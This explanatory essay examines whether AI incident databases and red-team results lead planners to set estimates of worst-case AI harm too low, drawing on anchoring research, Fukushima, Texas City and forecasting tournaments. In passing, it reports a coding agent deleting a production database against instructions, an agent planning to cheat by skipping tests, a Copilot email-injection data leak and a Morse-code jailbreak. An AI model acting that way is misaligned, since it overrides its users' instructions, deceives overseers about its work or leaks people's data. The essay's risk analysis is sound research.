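# How incident databases may anchor estimates of worst-case AI harm

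## Incident records, severity ceilings and the argument that links them

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which AI systems contributed to harm. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists examples including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a facial recognition system that got an innocent person arrested, and a trading algorithm that set off a market "flash crash". A second source of evidence is tests in which specialists try to make a model behave harmfully, often before the public can use it.

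People who plan for AI accidents and misuse can draw on both, but they also have to decide how large a harm to plan for. This is harder because the worst outcomes under discussion have no precedent. Planners who rely on the existing records may set the worst plausible harm too low, especially where a model can do something that no earlier system could. The suspected mechanism is what psychologists call anchoring, in which a figure people have already seen influences an estimate they should have made independently.

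### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote them in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* after reviewing more than 30 standards, laws and frameworks. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of those harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have led to an incident.

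A year earlier, the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* had used one example to distinguish the three terms. If a company sells self-driving cars with a known defect, that is a hazard. If one of the cars fails to stop at a junction but harms nobody, that is a near miss. If the car does harm someone, that is an incident. The stocktaking paper also defined "near miss" more narrowly than the later definitions did, limiting it to cases where circumstance, rather than a safety measure, prevented the harm. A car that runs the junction without hitting anyone reveals much the same defect as one that hits a cyclist, but a table of harms counts it as zero.

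Perset and Aranda define two levels of severity above the ordinary incident. The first is the serious incident, which involves a death or comparably grave damage. The second and more severe is the AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold, and jurisdictions may differ on what counts as serious.

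Some sources define "incident" more broadly than the OECD does. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident for the AI Incident Database as an alleged harm "or near harm" event, and classify harms that have yet to occur or become known as "issues". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. A published total of "AI incidents" may therefore include events in which nobody was hurt. The OECD's test, actual harm, is better suited to questions about severity.

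### The main public records

Four collections come up again and again.

- The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what goes in.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and uses language models to pick out incidents and hazards, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains.
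- The AIAAIC Repository, which the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes as independent of government and industry, began as a private project in June 2019 and collects controversies as well as incidents.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no events of its own: according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it takes some 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and reclassifies them by risk, cause and severity.

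The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* defines the tracker's severity scale, which has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", for each of 13 categories of harm. The scale applies to one incident at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

A newer and narrower catalogue includes both incident records and test results. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf, and marked whether each involved a real consequence for a real party. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without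 the user clicking on anything malicious in it. Replit's customer lost data, but nobody documented a loss from the Copilot attack, so Kumar and colleagues coded the attack as demonstrated capability. In the OECD's terms, the deletion is an incident and the email attack is a hazard.

### Red-teaming and elicitation

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. They may be specialists in one field, such as biology or computer security, or generalists with open-ended instructions. A red team can adapt its attack to the model it is testing, unlike a benchmark, which uses the same questions for every model. That freedom also makes results hard to compare, because they depend on who is on the team, its instructions,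 how many rounds it gets and which tools the model can use.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes one developer's list of techniques: prompt engineering (finding the wording that gets the best performance), fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and agentic tool usage (letting the model act through software). The developer says it aims to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. The reviewers gave this part of the policy half marks because it offered no evidence that the testers' efforts would match those of a real attacker.

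*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the version of the model. On this view, a claim about what a model can do describes only one test set-up unless it also reports how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability.

Evaluators also choose between measuring what a model usually does and what it can do at best. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that early warning requires measuring the best case. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. It looks harmless on an average score, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one.

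### What a severity ceiling is

A severity ceiling is the largest harm that people treat as worth preparing for in an estimate, plan or rule. Few people write one down. A hospital that stocks supplies for 200 casualties has a ceiling of 200, even if nobody there discussed the figure.

An insurer's ceiling is the size of loss it holds reserves for, which is easy to confuse with other quantities such as the average loss. Suppose an insurer has a file of 1,000 losses from AI failures, 999 of them at $1 million and one at $10 billion. The average loss is about $11 million, but an insurer with reserves of $11 million would be ruined by another $10 billion loss, so the average is useless as a ceiling. The insurer might instead set its ceiling at $10 billion or $50 billion.

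A severity ceiling is the worst harm judged plausible enough to justify the cost of preparing for it. This is different from the probability of catastrophe. Two underwriters can agree to reserve for $50 billion while disagreeing tenfold about the chance of such a loss next year, and a forecast that gives catastrophe a 1% chance doesn't specify how bad the catastrophe would be. The ceiling is also lower than any physical upper limit. No death toll can exceed the population of the planet, but a planner who prepared only for that case would have no useful response to smaller disasters.

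A ceiling is too low when it leaves out harms that a careful estimate would have found plausible enough to prepare for. Being able to imagine something worse is not enough. Whether the ceiling is anchored is a separate question. If the insurer chose $10 billion because that was the largest figure in the file, the ceiling is anchored, though it might happen to be right. If instead the insurer foresaw a $50 billion loss but decided it could not afford the reserves, the ceiling may well be too low, but because of the insurer's budget rather than the file.

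Companies and lawmakers seldom publish a ceiling as such. They publish thresholds and triggers, and a reader has to infer the ceiling from those.

A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage above which a rule or policy counts an outcome as catastrophic or severe. A rule about events that kill more than a certain number of people also covers an event that kills a thousand times as many, so a low threshold does not prove that the rule is based on a low severity ceiling. A better clue is whether the precautions the rule requires would help against the larger event.

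A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. If preliminary tests cannot rule out that a model is proficient in hazardous capabilities, the developer with the list of elicitation techniques runs in-depth tests to decide whether the model has reached the company's threshold. Because the threshold is defined by what a model can do, finding the severity ceiling behind it requires asking what harm the company had in mind when it chose that ability and that level.

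A reporting trigger is the set of conditions under which a law requires someone to report an incident. Triggers vary greatly in what they cover. In the text of the European Union's AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, one death is enough to make an incident "serious". Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that California's law on frontier models covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events at a handful of developers. Triggers determine which events reach the authorities, and so what evidence the authorities will have when they next revise a severity ceiling, though they do not set how much harm to prepare for.

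### The argument that ceilings come out too low

The case for concern has four premises.

1. People who set severity ceilings use the observed record as a reference.
2. The record misses severe events.
3. Red-team findings understate what a model can do in use.
4. When capabilities are new, statistics cannot make up the gap.

The argument concludes that the ceilings are too low. Relying on the record would still be safe if the record were complete, if tests revealed the harms it lacked, or if a statistician could extrapolate from the recorded events to the missing ones. Premises 2 to 4 rule out these possibilities. The conclusion follows only if all three are ruled out, at least for the harms that matter most.

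Many people intend incident records to serve as a reference. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) expect incident reports to help policymakers understand "current and future risks", and Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. But premise 1 is too weak to support the conclusion, because a planner can consult a record, notice how thin it is and make a large correction. The argument holds only if the record still pulls the planner's final estimate towards it after that correction.

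Premise 2 conflates two reasons why severe events may be missing from the record. Some may have happened without being recorded, since public databases contain only what somebody reported publicly or chose to submit, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes. Others have not happened yet. Better reporting would fix only the first problem.

Two reports support premise 3 by stating directly that tests miss things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that reliably supplied bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Neither report shows that tests understate danger overall.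 *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* lists reasons for error in both directions. Benchmarks can overstate a model's capabilities because they resemble the tasks that suit current training methods, and can understate them because thorough elicitation is expensive.

Premise 4 concerns extrapolation. Engineers can estimate the height of an unprecedented flood from the floods on record because the same river produces both. A new AI capability may be more like a new river. Wei and Heim note that abilities can emerge unexpectedly after a model's release and lead to unanticipated kinds of incident. How far premise 4 holds depends on how often that happens and how much of the old record still applies when it does.

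### The rival view

Others would reply that worst-case estimates need incident records, because an estimate that ignores them rests only on the imagination of whoever makes it. Mengesha and colleagues concede most of the records' faults but defend their usefulness. They write that raw counts mix up how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They take their remedy from epidemiology, where incomplete reporting is normal. The analyst defines the harm precisely, estimates exposure separately, and treats the recorded harm as a lower bound on the true total. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. This method accounts for incomplete records, but it tracks whether a known harm is growing or shrinking, and Mengesha and colleagues do not offer it as a way to find the worst case.

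The rival view also holds that incidents can push estimates up. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones, so reading through one gives a grimmer picture of AI than ordinary use would. Demonstrations can have the same effect. The paper on the Copilot email attack used the words "real-world exploit" in its title, although there was no documented harm to any customer. If planners start from the most alarming story they know and imagine something worse, they could set their ceilings too high. Vivid stories may instead raise people's estimates of how often AI does harm without changing their sense of how large a single event could be. Someone who has read a hundred accounts of single deaths may expect many more of them and still never consider an event that kills a thousand people at once.

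## What it means for a record to anchor an estimate

The case for concern depends on incident records still influencing planners' estimates after the planners have allowed for gaps in the records. "Anchoring" is the usual name for that influence, but people use the word for three different problems, and a regulator could have any one of them without the others. In psychology, it is a bias in which someone considers a number and then makes an estimate that is too close to it. In risk analysis, it can mean the mistaken inference that the worst event on record is the worst event possible. It can also describe an organisation that keeps using a past event as its planning standard after its own staff have reason to doubt that standard.

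### The psychological effect

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment that used a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. After a spin, each participant said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The participants thought the number was random, so it should not have affected their answers.

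In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman added a control group, whose median estimate of the Mississippi River's length was 800 miles. The median was 300 among people first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among people first asked about 2,000 miles. Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the effect by dividing the gap between these two medians by the gap between the two anchors, which gives (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70), or about 0.62. A score of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and a score of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The same calculation for the wheel gives 20/55, or about 0.36. The Mississippi is roughly 2,300 miles long, so the people who saw the high anchor came closest to the truth.

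The basic anchoring effect has replicated well. The Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring, which was tested with questions such as the height of Mount Everest. The statistician Andrew Gelman has also used the United Nations question in class. He gave students a computer-chosen number on paper and generally found that their answers shifted in the predicted direction.

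Numbers that people merely happen to see may not anchor their estimates. One well-known study reported that people predicted higher sales for a phone named P97 than for one named P17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists two attempts to reproduce this kind of result, and both failed. In the larger one, the standardised difference between the groups was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original study. The other also found no incidental anchoring, though standard anchoring was robust in the same research. People seem to have to consider a number as a possible answer before it affects them, so an official who has heard of an incident database but never opened it should be safe from this bias. Telling officials the largest death toll so far in a briefing and then asking them whether the next could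 be larger is much closer to what Tversky and Kahneman did.

Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. On the traditional account, people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, people who are rushed should give estimates closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In the two studies that departed from the classical procedure, anchoring disappeared. These results give little reason to expect that planners could avoid the bias just by taking more time.

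Another difficulty in applying this research to incident records is that they contain real information, so a sensible planner should give them some weight. The wheel's number, by contrast, was random, so any influence it had was an error. To show that a record anchored the planner, somebody would have to show that the record moved the estimate further than its information justified.

An experiment on causes of death is closer to the planner's situation. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from various causes. They gave some participants the accurate annual figure for deaths from motor vehicle accidents, 50,000, and gave others the accurate figure for electrocution, 1,000. Participants given the larger figure made higher estimates for most of the other causes, so a true number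 from a record of deaths can anchor people's estimates of other lethal harms. However, the participants estimated annual totals, not how bad a single event could get.

### The tsunami standard at Fukushima Daiichi

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) sought permission in the 1960s to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, it assumed a maximum tsunami height of about 3.1 metres. This was the highest level measured at the nearby port of Onahama, recorded in 1960 after a great earthquake in Chile. The company had in effect treated the worst event in a local record as the worst its plant would face. It raised the assumed height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres at the site and flooded the ground around the first four reactors, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling,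 and three reactor cores melted.

Ignorance explains at most part of the gap. In 2002 a Japanese government body concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's own analysts modelled one off Fukushima and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and left its defences much as they were.

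By 2008, TEPCO's analysts had produced a much larger figure, and people inside the company could see that the record might not show the maximum. The company did not act on the estimate and kept the planning height low because changing the approved standard would have been expensive and managers doubted the model behind the new figure. Better statistics would have done little about either problem.

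Planners at Onagawa, a plant on the same coast north of Fukushima, started from a similar record but set a very different ceiling, so the record evidently left them a good deal of freedom. The Tohoku Electric Power Company's original survey of past tsunamis there also suggested a height of about 3 metres. Its planners considered older disasters, such as the tsunami of 869, and built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. The 2011 wave there was about 13 metres high, and the reactors shut down safely.

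### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, reported that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history, even though three workers had died there that year.

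BP then commissioned an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel concluded in its 2007 report that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Personal injuries mostly come from falls, vehicles and tools, whereas explosions come from failures to contain flammable or toxic material. A company can therefore become much better at preventing personal injuries while its pressure vessels and alarms deteriorate.

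TEPCO had at least started from a record of the right kind of event, tsunamis, whereas BP relied on a record of the wrong kind. An AI company would repeat BP's mistake if it took a falling number of harmful chatbot replies as a sign that its models had become less useful for attacking a power grid. More data would only make the misleading trend look more reliable. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues by critics with experience in risk and insurance, gives a parallel from finance, where the hedge funds whose past results had looked strongest proved the most exposed when extreme events struck in 2008.

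Fukushima and Texas City are well known because they were disasters. Many other organisations must have based their plans on past events and never faced anything worse, and nobody writes inquiry reports about them. So the two accidents show that competent organisations make these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasts about AI offer a more direct test of whether people rely too heavily on the past. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people estimated the chances of various global disasters. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been very accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams and wrote down their reasons.

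Rose Hadshar reported the tournament's forecasts on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The organisers fixed the size of the disaster and asked only how likely it was, so these numbers are not upper limits on severity. They show how people reason about harms that AI has never caused.

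Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by September 2025, when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of those 38 concerned AI's scores on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had thought AI's actual results were unlikely.

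| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years too late. But the four misses aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that alone would have made all four forecasts wrong.

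The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a different panel twice how important AI is likely to be, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups' forecasts are now very similar. The survey did not repeat the question about extinction, so it can't show whether superforecasters would still answer 0.38%.

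The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already most of the increase both groups had predicted.

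### Do base rates explain the misses?

One possible explanation is that the forecasters relied too heavily on base rates. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened before, and superforecasters are known for starting from one and adjusting. AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so anyone who starts from AI's record starts near zero. Some of what the tournament's participants wrote fits this explanation. Hadshar quotes a rationale in which one team called the deaths of 10% of the population a "very low probability event based on the base rate".

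But in Hadshar's summary, the main arguments in the rationales were about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Participants pointed out that people in remote places would be hard to reach and that humans would fight back. These are claims about how a disaster would unfold, and the people making them may have reached low estimates without using past frequencies much.

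A survey after the tournament separated two of these considerations. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or something equally transformative, existed by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Some of the superforecasters' optimism therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive by 2070. But disagreement over timing can't explain the large gap that remained when both groups assumed it would.

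The base-rate explanation fits the questions about climate technology less well. If forecasters habitually expected the future to look like the past, they should have underestimated progress there too, but they overestimated it. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters may have given too much weight to announced targets, which would be a different anchor from the historical record.

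Most individual participants would also have done better by relying on the record more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This offers limited reassurance to a planner who cares about the worst case, because a rule that always predicts no disaster will score very well until a disaster happens.

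Other forecasts about AI show no consistent bias towards the past. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, checked where outcomes fell within the ranges predicted by forecasters on the site Metaculus. If forecasters consistently underestimated AI, the outcomes would cluster at the high end of those ranges. With all the questions pooled, the outcomes were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no evidence of bias.

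Forecasts for 2025 were often good too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected scores to rise from 24.5% to 60%, about three-quarters of the actual rise to 72.6%. The clear failure was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Of these benchmarks, Cybench is the closest to measuring a dangerous capability, though one bad miss among several could be chance.

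An estimate that starts from a base rate also depends on which base rate is used. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects historical comparisons for the risk that AI causes extinction or takes control of humanity's resources. Depending on the comparison, the starting probability of extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on the subject in 2023. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, traces part of the gap to where each side began. Both reasoned from history, but the sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned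 group began from cases in which a more capable species had driven others to extinction.

Reliance on base rates could explain the tournament's low forecasts for AI, but the evidence doesn't establish that it does. To test this properly, researchers could ask forecasters to write down their base rate before forecasting, then check whether those who stayed closest to it made the largest errors.

### Experiments on AI estimates

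No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing an AI incident record lowers people's estimates of the worst harm AI could do. In the closest studies, researchers varied how they asked people about AI, and this sometimes had very large effects on the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

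The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that anchoring best explains the drop. The examples may have pulled answers down towards tiny probabilities, or the percentage format may have pushed them up, since people seldom use percentages below 1%. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A comparison with lightning strikes is also very different from a file of AI incidents.

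Wording affects experts' estimates too, though perhaps less strongly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers about future milestones in two ways. Some questions gave a probability and asked for the year by which AI would have reached the milestone with that probability, while others gave a year and asked for the probability. The two versions produced different forecasts on every prediction question. Estimates of extinction risk have varied less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey, researchers randomly received one of three questions about the risk, and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10%. Since AI safety planning involves more specialists than members of the public, the large swing among college graduates may overstate the problem.

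A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give several groups of risk analysts the same account of a new AI system. Each group would also get an incident file whose worst event killed 1, 100 or 10,000 people, except for a control group, which would get no file. Everyone would then estimate the largest death toll worth preparing for. To separate anchoring from sensible learning, the researchers could tell participants that the files were chosen at random from a larger collection, and show some of them how much the files left out. If the estimates still followed the worst event in the file, the experiment would provide the missing support for premise 1.

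### Vivid incidents and missing ones

The rival view holds that vivid incidents can push estimates up. When they do, the likely mechanism is what Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Participants in the 1978 study of causes of death showed this pattern, overestimating deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and floods and underestimating deaths from quieter ones such as diabetes and asthma.

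A sufficiently bad event in the record can raise the level of harm a government worries about, and policy can then change very quickly. In 2010 the German government extended the operating lives of its nuclear plants. Within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut eight reactors and committed to closing the rest by 2022. That may have been a reasonable response to new evidence, an overreaction to a frightening event, or partly both.

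But availability raises estimates only for events that people can bring to mind. A kind of harm that AI has never caused has no victims to interview and no database entry, so availability tends to make it seem less likely. For new capabilities, availability and anchoring could therefore both lower estimates. Films can have the opposite effect by making some unprecedented disasters easy to picture. As titotal notes, someone who has watched a film about a killer AI may overestimate the chance of an AI attack. But planners may still overlook unprecedented disasters that films haven't depicted.

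## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

Even a planner who was immune to anchoring would misjudge worst-case harm if the record left out the worst events. The second premise of the case for concern is that AI incident databases leave them out. Whether they do depends on how events get into the databases and how editors and annotators then describe them.

### How the databases find events

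The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit what they notice. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up alerts or run searches. Editors then group the reports of each event into one incident.

By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database, according to Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The articles came mainly from American and European newspapers, including 143 from the Guardian.

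The OECD's automated monitor receives articles in clusters, each about one event. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a follow-up article published a week later as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues also found that the monitor's language models let through articles about general trends and unexploited vulnerabilities.

Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but its scope is wider. It includes controversies and defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". One entry concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its image generator, which may not count as an incident under a definition that requires harm. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in May 2024, 47% of them from the United States.

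The totals have grown a lot since then. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2026. By mid-September, the database's latest incident was number 1697, though the numbering can have gaps. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections in September 2026. They checked that each of the monitor's reports involved actual harm, and they grouped later lawsuits and investigations with the original event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the monitor's own count a few months earlier, so the monitor's size comes partly from double counting and loose filtering. But 6,129 of the merged incidents, more than two-thirds, were in neither of the other two databases. Human editors had missed these incidents even though news outlets had reported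 them.

### Six filters between an event and an entry

If a hospital's AI triage system sends home a patient who then dies, the case must pass through six filters to enter an incident database, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

1. **Detection:** someone has to be able to see that harm occurred.
2. **Attribution:** someone has to recognise that the AI system contributed, rather than blaming the illness or a nurse.
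3. **Recording:** someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** a contributor or news feed has to pick up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

An event has to pass every filter, so its overall chance of being recorded is the product of its chances at each stage. An event with a 90% chance at each of the six stages gets into the database 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If attribution is difficult and the chance at that stage falls to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 6%.

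Acute events with an obvious AI system and an English-speaking victim enter incident databases most easily. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is at the other extreme. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Events that somebody detected but had reasons to keep quiet about fall in between. They include terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security, and could easily include a severe event.

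It is often unclear whether a cyberattack involved AI. The telecommunications company Verizon's annual survey of data breaches counted 1,300 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance in the year to October 2025, but no public source records how many involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for AI-enabled breaches at large financial organisations in that year and found two matching entries. They concluded that they could not tell whether the problem was growing.

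It is also hard to identify the causes of incidents involving AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, because companies may consider it too sensitive to publish. In one OpenAI evaluation, the chain of thought showed that an agent planned to cheat by skipping software tests. Someone who saw only the finished program might have attributed the fault to an ordinary bug.

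Sometimes the evidence of an incident no longer exists. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) warn that logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed, so they expect even a mandatory reporting system to have gaps.

Records can still be much fuller when companies have to report. The US road safety regulator requires reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it logged 1,021 reports for 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury, and some crashes may appear twice. Even so, those reports cover one kind of AI system in one country in one year, while the AI Incident Database had only 1,460 incidents of every kind.

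### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the gap for one harm. They asked in how many conversations each year a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. Each such conversation counted as a harm, whether or not anyone was injured afterwards.

A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

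Six of the 12 entries described individual cases, and three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composite reports about many conversations. Two of these accounted for nearly the whole estimate: a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The apparent increase from two harms to at least 10,000 therefore came mostly from the publication of these two documents.

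The researchers made a separate estimate from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it had published figures on how often its models responded badly. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of US chatbot use and calculated about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The top of the range from the database is less than 3% of the 2025 figure. The 4 million figure is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble ChatGPT's, but an error in that assumption would not easily explain such a large gap.

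The database could miss millions of such conversations and still contain the worst individual outcomes, because families sue over deaths and newspapers report them. Most of the missing conversations presumably did not end in a death. For a planner interested in the largest single event, the gap is therefore much less worrying than its size suggests.

But that depends on what counts as a single event. If one faulty version of a model gives bad advice in a million conversations, an editor could record a million incidents or just one. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database treats it as one incident, although each family could have had its own entry. Another entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than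 a dozen fatal accidents. Someone looking for the deadliest entry could mistake the combined toll for that of one crash.

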